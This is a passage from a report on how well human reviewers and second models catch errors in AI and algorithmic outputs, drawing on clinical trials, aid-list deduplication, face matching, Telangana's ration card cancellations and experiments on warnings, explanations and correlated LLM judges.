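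Thirty-three serious adverse events occurred during the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. This is reassuring, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The result also doesn't show whether officers stopped dangerous advice from reaching patients or received very little of it.

### What officers did with red alerts

The researchers looked more closely at 1,000 cases in which the model raised a red alert. The panel rated the advice and judged whether the officer's decision to follow it or not was clinically justified.

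| What was assessed | Result | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
| | Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
| What the officer did | Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| | Followed it partly | 573 |
| | Did not follow it | 232 |
| The officer's decision | Justified | 284 |
| | Not justified | 716 |

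The officers usually made poor decisions about the advice, even though most of it was good. Of the 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice, the panel put 11 in the worst category.

From these totals one can work out a minimum for under-reliance. Start with the 716 unjustified decisions. At most 195 of them can be cases in which the officer followed the advice fully, and at most 82 can concern advice that was neutral or unsafe. That leaves

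716 − 195 − 82 = 439

So in at least 439 of the 1,000 cases, an officer rejected safe advice, or followed only part of it, without a good clinical reason. The true number may well be higher, because the calculation puts as many unjustified decisions as possible in the other two groups.

The officers clearly had trouble with the sound advice. They also received 42 pieces of unsafe advice, and the totals are compatible with their having caught nearly all of these or hardly any. Even if they followed all 42, they accepted unsafe advice less than a tenth as often as they wrongly set aside safe advice. Accepting unsafe advice may still have mattered more in an individual case, since one dangerous dose can do more harm than ten missed follow-up tests.

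An officer who had followed every red alert would have acted on safe advice about 92% of the time. The officers often had the better option in front of them and did not take it, which undermines the assumption that a person who is free to choose will improve on the model's advice. The comparison does not justify always following the tool, because officers would then have followed the 11 worst recommendations too, and safe advice is not always important enough to act on.

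Some of these decisions may have been more reasonable than they looked. The model had only what the officer had typed, while the officer could also see and talk to the patient. A mother might have said that she could not pay for a test, or that her child had already taken the recommended drug. If the officer did not write this down, a physician judging the case from the record would see good advice and no reason for ignoring it. Missing notes probably do not explain most of the 439 cases, but the totals do not show how many they explain.

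The sample also doesn't represent all consultations. A red alert appeared only when the model flagged a serious problem, so the sample leaves out the many patients for whom the officer's judgment broadly matched the model's output. If one in ten consultations set off a red alert, for example, a 71.6% rate of unjustified responses to those alerts would amount to about 7% of all consultations.

A more worrying gap is that the sample contains no cases in which the model gave a dangerous plan a green signal. An officer would have had no advice to accept or reject, and the signal might have reassured her. So the 4.2% of unsafe advice is not the tool's overall error rate either.

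### Call screeners who could see more than the score

An older case from American child welfare is more encouraging about people's ability to catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. A statistical tool gave them a risk score for each case, based on administrative records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The researchers could work out the correct scores, so the fault gave them an unplanned test of human review.

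The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. No one had told them about the fault, and they did not catch every error.

The screeners had information besides the score. They had just heard the caller's report, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history themselves. If the score was low but the caller described a frightened child with bruises, a screener had a specific reason to doubt the score. A Signpost moderator is in a similar position when she knows that an office has moved.

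The Kenyan officers had independent information too, but they used the AI's advice badly. Having information that the model lacks helps a person notice when the model is wrong, but it can also make her too confident in her own plan when the model is right. The difference in tasks also helps explain the contrast with the screeners. A screener compares one number with her impression of a case, whereas a clinical officer has to decide whether a written comment is a good reason to change a treatment she has already chosen.

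### Advice that staff leave unused

Staff can also stop consulting a useful tool. In Los Angeles, caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits tried a chatbot. According to Nava PBC, it looks up programme rules and explains them in plain language. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial in which the chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest client scenarios. But when caseworkers used it in their everyday work during a 14-week pilot, use tended to decline. Caseworkers may ask less because they have learned the rules or because opening another window is a nuisance. Clients would lose out only in the second case, and the decline alone does not show which reason applied.

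Staff's acceptance of AI text can be just as hard to interpret. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*, an account by the developer, reports that helpline counsellors edited some AI summaries of their conversations but often used them largely unchanged. When counsellors marked a summary as inaccurate, it was usually because the chat had been very short and three paragraphs about it made no sense. An unchanged summary might mean that the counsellor read it and found it correct, or that she had moved on to the next caller without checking it. She could at least compare the summary with her memory of the conversation, which a supervisor reading it later could not do.

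In Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, 49 of the 89 volunteers surveyed said they used generative AI in their work, 30 said they did not and 10 were unsure. Ali and colleagues found reasons for avoiding it that had little to do with the quality of the answers. For some volunteers, carrying a phone or going online could be dangerous. Others worried about giving a chatbot sensitive details about the people they help. Leaving a phone at home before crossing a checkpoint is a sound decision about risk, so avoiding AI for such reasons should not be called under-reliance.

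The volunteers' fears about donors are closer to the Kenyan problem. Some thought that reports written with AI could damage their credibility with the donors who pay for food and medical aid. A volunteer might therefore discard an accurate draft and spend time writing one that is no better, or use the draft without disclosing it.

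## Can errors about who receives aid be caught?

Moderators and clinical officers usually know something about a case that the model does not, but someone who checks an aid list may know only what is in the records. Her decision can stop a family's food. Aid organisations add people to their lists, merge records that seem to belong to one person, and remove people who seem ineligible. They can make errors of wrongful exclusion, which leaves out someone who should receive aid, and wrongful inclusion, which keeps someone who shouldn't receive it or gives one person two rations.

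### How deduplication works

People often register twice without meaning to cheat. As WFP explains, families move to escape violence or find food, their names have several spellings, and relief often begins before organisations have synchronised their systems. Deduplication usually has five steps:

1. Enrol: staff record a person's name and often a photograph, fingerprints or an iris scan. Caribou's *User journey through humanitarian identification systems* describes this as commonly taking place during registration or immediately afterwards.
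2. Compare: software gives the new record a similarity score against every record already on the list.
3. Rank: the software sorts the likely matches by score.
4. Review: a person examines the doubtful pairs.
5. Block or clear: staff deactivate the duplicate record or confirm that the two records belong to different people.

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes the face. The similarity score for two photographs is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches.

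WFP's registration platform, SCOPE, automatically passes records that score below 96, flags those above 144 as duplicates, and sends only those from 96 to 144 to a person. A flag alone does not block anyone, because WFP's *Deactivating Duplicated Identities* requires programme staff to confirm and sign off on the records first. WFP's *Downloading a Duplicated Identities List* explains how staff can take the list into the field to investigate. The sign-off protects people only if staff look at the evidence again instead of approving the software's list.

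If a reviewer is still unsure about a pair in this middle band after comparing the photographs, she passes the case to a supervisor, who compares the fingerprints. This is a good arrangement because fingerprints are new evidence, whereas a second person looking at the same two photographs might make the same mistake. But a reviewer who is confident and wrong won't pass the case to the supervisor, so the fingerprints won't be compared.

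The cash charity GiveDirectly tested facial identification as a way to find duplicates. According to GiveDirectly's *How facial identification technology could help our field ops*, a technology partner ran the photographs through an algorithm, and people then checked a shortlist of ambiguous pairs. GiveDirectly's team investigated a case only if both the algorithm and the human check found a duplicate. Requiring both to agree protects more innocent people but also lets more real duplicates through.

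Protecting people's data can make review harder. Biometric Update's *ICRC develops decentralized biometric deduplication method for humanitarian aid* describes Janus, a design in which a cryptographic exchange between two computers produces only a "yes" or "no" on whether someone is already registered. This reduces the risk that a hostile government will obtain a database of faces. However, a clerk who gets only a "yes" has no second photograph to compare with the person at her desk, so she has to check the answer some other way.

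### What WFP says about its photo service

WFP's newer Enterprise Deduplication Service, which is separate from the matching in SCOPE, compares names and photographs. WFP plans to add biometric data such as fingerprints. The system flags records that appear to belong to the same person, and a staff member makes the final decision. WFP has deployed it in Mali and piloted it in seven other countries, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Uganda.

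WFP reports that the service helped save more than $431,000 in six months in Mali in 2025, and projects savings of at least $4.7 million in 2026. At 70 cents a meal, the projected savings would pay for about 6.7 million meals. The benefit is large if the blocked records were duplicates. But an organisation also spends less when it wrongly blocks a family, so the savings do not show how often the decisions were right.

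WFP's account mentions expert reviews and external audits of data protection, but it gives no error rates. At least two would be useful for assessing the software, and *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* gives standard definitions of both. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. WFP would also need to measure how often its staff reject false matches and how often they confirm real ones.

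Staff have the final say, but they can make mistakes too. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans* that WFP's Magan Naidoo acknowledged that human teams take an immense amount of time to go through the records and still make errors. He was explaining why WFP uses AI, but people who check the AI's flags can make the same kinds of error.

### Passport officers and look-alikes

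The best measurements of this kind of checking come from outside humanitarian work. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on a task modelled on their work. Software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs for the faces most similar to an applicant's. Participants saw the applicant with a list of eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick the same person or answer that none matched. Half the lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant.

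The passport officers who routinely check such lists did no better than untrained people, but specialist examiners, who analyse faces in suspected fraud cases, did much better. A later study, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the test to "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
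| Passport review officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Super-recognisers (later study) | 7 | 76% |

Someone who answered "none of these" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review officers, without finding any duplicates or accusing anyone. The examiners missed real matches about as often as the other groups, but did better because they picked the wrong face less often. Picking the wrong face could cause an innocent family to lose its food.

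The officers checked an average of 60 lists a day, yet those with long service were no more accurate than newer colleagues. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an aid organisation that gives the work to its longest-serving clerk may not be choosing its best reviewer.

Children were harder to match than adults in a separate experiment with students. Accuracy was 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13 and 45.1% for adults, even though the children's photographs were taken closer together in time. This is a concern for aid lists that include whole families, because a child's registration photograph can soon be out of date.

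These percentages do not apply directly to WFP. Its reviewers may have more time, more recent photographs and, in SCOPE, fingerprints, but their images may also be worse if taken in crowded places under poor light. Comparing two faces is easier than searching a list of eight, but even in good laboratory conditions people get about 20% to 30% of unfamiliar pairs wrong, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025).

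Hua and colleagues had 129 people judge pairs of faces and then reconsider after seeing the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by always following it. When the system was wrong, its verdict made them less accurate. Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of wrong verdicts they accepted, though the system gave only two wrong verdicts for each time limit.

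The same experiment shows a weakness in relying on reviewers to ask for help when they are unsure. Before seeing any advice, participants who chose "definitely" were right only 73.9% of the time. If SCOPE's reviewers were similar, about a quarter of their most confident decisions would be wrong, and nobody would compare the fingerprints in those cases.

Rare errors are easier to miss in this task too. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. An aid worker who sees mostly real duplicates may therefore miss the rare pair that shows two different people.

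Mueller and colleagues ran their own experiments with a system that made no errors on the test faces, and told participants it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Some participants saw the system's similarity score, while others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by a similar amount, but nobody got every pair right, because people overruled correct verdicts. Those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", which would get someone removed from an aid list.

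Other details in the record can also affect a reviewer's judgement. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photograph of a criminal suspect and three look-alikes, none of whom was the suspect. In one task, 110 people picked a look-alike. Randomly assigned confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not which one people picked. In another task, people most often picked the candidate whose invented biography included similar crimes. Most participants failed an attention check, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a note on an aid record about suspected fraud could plausibly make two faces seem more alike.

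### Why the human check is so hard

The reviewer sees two people whom the software has selected from thousands or millions because they look alike. White and colleagues conclude that searching a huge database makes the human task significantly harder, because a larger database is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the applicant.

Whether a reviewer can catch the software's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If the software missed a match because of poor light, an injury or a face mask, a person may recognise the cause and see that both photographs show the same woman. If it matched two different women, they probably share the features that a person would also use to compare them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) makes this argument and calls for researchers to test human oversight separately for each kind of error.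 In deduplication, reviewers mostly see pairs that the software has flagged as possible matches, so its mistakes among them are false matches, which are harder for a person to catch.

The number of false matches grows quickly with the size of the list. If a list has N people and the software wrongly matches a share f of all pairs of different people, the expected number of false matches is

N × (N − 1) / 2 × f

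Tests of commercial software often set the false match rate, f, at one in a million. In an illustrative camp of 50,000 people, that would produce about 1,250 false matches, and in a camp twice as large, about 5,000. An organisation can choose a stricter threshold, but it will miss more real duplicates. This calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely to produce a false match, but a camp contains many siblings and cousins who look alike.

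Suppose the camp of 50,000 also has 1,000 real pairs of duplicate records and the software finds 950 of them. Reviewers then have 2,200 pairs to check, which takes 110 hours at three minutes each. If they correctly judge 75% of the real duplicates and 75% of the false matches, they confirm about 712 real duplicates but also mark about 312 pairs of different people as duplicates. Compared with blocking every flagged record, review prevents three quarters of the wrongful matches, but about 30% of the pairs marked as duplicates are still wrong.

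In *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers made more false matches and found fewer real ones with lists of 100 candidate images than with shorter lists. Layout can matter too. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), untrained people searching 50 faces made fewer false matches when they saw several together in a grid.

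Sending staff only the uncertain pairs, as SCOPE does with its middle band, saves them a lot of time. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests this approach because the software it tested made more of its errors near the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that the errors occur in hard cases, which people may be unable to correct. The middle band therefore needs either reviewers who are unusually good at comparing faces or evidence other than faces.

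The best way to check whether two records belong to the same person may be to see the people in person. If two sisters can come to the registration desk together, a clerk can see in a minute that they are not one person. This check requires field staff and a way to reach both women, and many organisations have closed the offices where it could happen. It also has to happen before anyone blocks the sisters' records, because a family may miss a distribution while it waits for an appointment.

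### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

The Indian state of Telangana cancelled food assistance first and checked afterwards. This was state food assistance, not humanitarian aid, but the decisions are similar. From 2014 to 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera.

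Samagra Vedika, an algorithmic system, played a part in these decisions but did not cause all of them. The state introduced it to the food programme only in 2016, as a pilot. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* links the deletions to a deduplication exercise that followed the addition of Aadhaar numbers (India's biometric IDs) to the ration database.

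Samagra Vedika combines up to 30 government databases to build a profile of each person. Because the databases record names and addresses differently, it uses machine learning to decide which entries belong to the same person. It then checks for anything that makes a family ineligible, such as a car, a regular job or a business. A false match can therefore make a poor family appear ineligible because of a car that belongs to someone else.

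This happened to Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad. The system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. She says no official visited the three rooms where she lived with 12 relatives. A visit would have given an official good reason to doubt that they owned a car.

The rules still required physical checks, and officials could reject the algorithm's result if they provided reasons and evidence. Rejecting it took more work than accepting it, which probably discouraged officials from correcting it, as extra work did in the emissions experiment. The investigation found that officials often accepted the algorithm's result even after people had proved their eligibility. This finding is based on interviews, documents and individual cases, so it does not show what share of flags officials overruled.

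Bee's case shows that a person can still be refused after officials admit an error. With help from a charity, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials agreed that the algorithm had made a mistake, but then refused her application for a card, saying her family's income was too high. The investigation disputes this.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in the state's information technology department, defended the system to the investigators. He said the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, which is a fair reason to want a different method. He also said several departments had tested samples and found very high accuracy. But the state refused to release the source code and data formats, and published no data that would let outsiders verify its claims.

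In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. The state had cancelled them without giving cardholders a hearing. The judges told the state that it could not cancel cards before verifying them, as Chowdhury (2022), in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, reports. The results available up to July 2022 were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
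| Cancelled cards covered by the order | about 1.9 million |
| Applications for re-verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

The investigators divide 15,471 by 205,734 and conclude that the state wrongfully cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards. The government had claimed that its system linked a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The two figures measure different things, because a family can wrongly lose its card for other reasons, and some families may have become eligible only after losing their cards.

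The 7.5% rate may not apply to all 1.9 million cards. People who applied may have been more likely to be eligible than those who did not, which would make the overall rate lower. But officials who trusted the algorithm may also have rejected valid applications again, which would make it higher. Officials did approve more than 15,000 applications after the court ordered them to look again, with more than half of all applications still waiting.

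Winning an appeal did not necessarily restore food. In November 2023 the state's High Court found two petitioners eligible, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the state was using the same technology to assess new applications.

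### What complaints and appeals can find

Appeals are a second form of review, and the person who appeals usually knows things that neither the software nor the reviewer knows, such as whether she has a car or a twin. She also has a strong reason to point out the error. A team too small to check every removal could direct its field visits to people who appeal.

But appeals correct only the errors that people report and officials accept. The share of wrongful exclusions corrected is the share of wrongly excluded people who appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that officials uphold. For example, if a programme wrongly removes 1,000 families, 40% of them appeal, and officials uphold 60% of those appeals, then 240 families regain aid and 760 remain without it.

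An organisation can easily calculate its overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, but this is a poor measure of its error rate. A low rate may mean most removals were correct or the people deciding appeals defer to the software, while a high rate may mean removals were careless or only people with very strong evidence appealed. The organisation can learn more by also visiting a random sample of removed families who did not appeal.

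In Telangana, applications for re-verification amounted to only about a quarter of the cancelled cards. Some of the cardholders who didn't apply were probably ineligible, had moved away or had died. Others may not have known they could apply. People who receive no notice may first learn of their removal when a shopkeeper refuses them rice. If they don't know the reason, they can't tell which document would disprove it.

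Bee needed a charity's help to trace a car she had never owned. A displaced person may also have no phone, no money to travel to an office, or no one who can write the complaint in the right language. She may fear that her family will lose the rest of its aid if she complains. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) describes people caught in a "bureaucratic maze" with little or no access to remedy. The people who most need the food may also have the most trouble appealing.

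An appeal is more likely to catch a mistake if a different official decides it and visits the family or asks for new evidence. The official who approved the removal may simply repeat her decision if she looks at the same screen again. Delay also harms a family removed by mistake, because restoring rations later does not feed them in the meantime. An organisation could keep supplying food while it decides an appeal, though it would sometimes feed an ineligible family for a few more weeks.

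Appeals are much worse at finding wrongful inclusions than wrongful exclusions. A family that receives two rations has no reason to complain, and its neighbours may not know or may not want to report it. A hotline can bring in tips, but some will come from people with a grudge. Staff have to look for missed duplicates themselves, for example by checking a random sample of the records the software accepted as unique.

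The two kinds of error therefore show up in different figures. Deduplication produces a count of duplicates and the money saved, while appeals produce a count of people the organisation wrongly removed. A manager who sees only the deduplication figures will tend to loosen the threshold so that the software flags more records, and one who sees only the appeals figure will tend to tighten it. None of these figures includes families that never managed to register, because they have no record for the software to compare and no decision to appeal.

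## Which changes to the review catch more errors?

An appeal can correct a mistake only after the mistake has affected someone. Organisations can also change the review itself so that reviewers catch more mistakes before then. Almost all the evidence on such changes comes from experiments with doctors or paid online participants, and none comes from aid organisations.

Most changes also take time, which a short-staffed team has little of. In the illustrative information service described earlier, two people with 480 minutes a day between them review 120 of the 200 drafts and correct 24 of the 50 errors. A change helps this team only if it lets them correct more than 24 errors in the same 480 minutes.

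### Warnings and confidence signals

A confidence signal shows the reviewer which outputs to doubt most. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such signals in their second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their first trial had shown that wrong advice misleads doctors in Pakistan. In the second, 72 doctors with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

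One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determines the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. A safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

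Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the signals are inexpensive, but the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. The score covers all six cases, so if the signals made no difference in the three sound cases, they added about 15 points in the three flawed ones. The doctors saw both signals together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the general accuracy figure or the coloured light helped more.

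The signals may work less well on mistakes a model makes by itself. A second model may easily spot an error a researcher inserted into good advice, but is less likely to spot one it would have made too. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice. Averaging can also hide useful disagreement between raters. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, for example, and the raters give 100%, 100% and 60%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange, although one rater has serious doubts.

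Reviewers can check a light in a second, but they need longer to act on it. If the light is red for 40 of the 200 drafts and they spend three extra minutes on each, the extra work takes two hours, a quarter of their time. If the light is orange for nearly every draft, reviewers will probably stop noticing it.

### When the model withholds an answer

In selective prediction, the software hides the answers it is likely to have got wrong and leaves those cases for a person to decide alone. Developers often test such systems in simulations, which assume that the person decides just as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

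The clinicians chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in cases based on real records. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with a model that rated how likely each cause was. For 125 clinicians, the software showed every rating. For the other 134, it hid the wrong ratings and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

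The table covers only the decisions for which the software had a rating it should hide.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings removed almost all the unnecessary treatment that wrong ratings had caused, but missed treatment stayed about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong ratings. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missed treatment may harm these patients more than unnecessary treatment. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in errors on later cases. The accuracy figures also have wide margins of error.

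A withheld answer can mislead because a clinician may take "no rating" to mean "no disease". This happened even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a missing rating implied nothing about whether the disease was present. The remaining ratings can also steer attention. If the screen shows pneumonia as likely and gives no rating for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. The researchers suggest both explanations but did not test them separately. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed to cope better, but they were also older and more often physicians.

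An aid organisation could run into the same problem with a tool that lists a family's likely needs. If the tool marks food and shelter as likely and leaves protection blank, a caseworker may record two needs and never ask about violence. Withholding the whole assessment would be safer, as would stopping her from closing the form until she fills in the blank herself. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong answers in that experiment.

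Their experiment used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide. A real model has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, so staff will still see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Withholding answers also adds work: if the model in the illustrative service withholds 40 drafts and staff need 7 minutes to write each reply, that takes 280 of their 480 minutes.

### Judging before seeing the draft

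A reviewer could form her own view before seeing a draft, which may reduce how much the draft anchors her. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated a quantity after seeing background information and a number meant to anchor them. Those who saw the anchor first stayed closer to it than those who saw the background first. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 40, the average results would correspond to estimates of about 71 when the anchor came first and 81 when the background did. An information service could therefore show its reviewers the woman's message before the model's reply, which would require almost no extra resources.

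A stricter design makes the reviewer commit to an answer, or give a reason for accepting the AI's, before she can continue. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, an idea that comes from checklists and "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing functions also made people rely less on correct predictions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

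Measures that force people to think also depend on their willingness to do it. The designs in *To Trust or to Think* were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 participants who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A reviewer with 80 replies waiting can type "looks fine" in a compulsory "reason" box each time.

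An experiment with 70 clinicians gives little support to the idea that the person must give an opinion before the AI does. Everett, Bunning and Chen report in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. In both AI arrangements, the software then produced a synthesis of the two opinions, and setting them side by side may have mattered more than the order.

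When the clinician answered first, the AI tended to repeat her diagnoses, even though it was instructed to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports on a sample of 58 cases from the trial. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A clinician who took that agreement as confirmation would partly have been relying on her own opinion. Agreement between the two means little unless each answers without seeing the other's view.

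Even a short pause on each draft takes a lot of time across a whole queue. If the two reviewers spent one extra minute per draft noting the answer they expect, they would get through only 87 drafts. Even if they then caught every error in those drafts, they would correct about 22, compared with 24 without the pause. Such a pause is better kept for the few outputs that could do serious harm.

### Explanations and links to sources

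An explanation gives reviewers more to check, but it can also persuade them to accept the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an LLM. The researchers varied whether the response was right and whether it came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

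| What came with the LLM's answer | Participants correct when the LLM was right | Participants correct when the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The last column resembles a catch rate. It is low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more useful than the percentages. Explanations made people agree with the LLM more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit when the LLM was wrong.

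Explanations did help when they contained a contradiction, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave figures that make it about half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time with these explanations, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Software could therefore help reviewers by highlighting contradictions.

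Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of links that an LLM supplies. An aid team could show the relevant passage and its date next to the draft, so that the reviewer sees the evidence without having to look for it. Sources without explanations produced the largest improvement in the table, and added only about 11 seconds per question when the LLM was right and 30 when it was wrong.

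In five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only if checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The format of an explanation may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several kinds of LLM explanation in 2,020 assessments by radiologists, who were more accurate with a step-by-step explanation than with a diagnosis alone.

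### A second reviewer

Two reviewers catch more errors than one, but often fewer than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose 250 replies are wrong, and 30% of them contain errors that neither reviewer can see. If each reviewer catches 80% of the visible errors, the first finds 140 and the second finds 28 of the 35 visible errors that the first missed. Together they catch 168, or 67% of the total. Each reviewer alone catches 56% of all errors, so if their misses were independent, they would catch about 202 together. A third reviewer with the same knowledge could add at most seven, because the other 75 errors are invisible to all three.

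The same limit applies when one of the two checkers is a machine. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, notes that settling disagreements between an AI and human readers can correct the AI's errors only if the humans don't make the same ones. The second reviewer should therefore know something the first does not, such as the language or the neighbourhood, and shouldn't see the first verdict before giving her own.

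People may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms who received a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. But AI also raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with two human readers (85.0%). The paper also cites a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. The number of independent human readings halved and cancer detection did not fall, but disagreements that needed further discussion rose by 38%, which adds work for a short-staffed team.

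For the illustrative service, a second check is a poor use of time while other drafts are still unchecked. A first check takes 4 minutes on average, including corrections, and removes 0.2 errors, or one error every 20 minutes. A second check takes about 2.4 minutes and removes 0.04 errors, or one error an hour, because a draft that someone has already reviewed is much less likely to be wrong.

### Checks by another model

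A second model can check every draft in minutes and doesn't tire, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. When one model graded another's answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

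Newer models have not escaped this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLMs judge which of two responses was better. They summarise shared mistakes with a formula for the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Five small open models, each run with two styles of prompt, made ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

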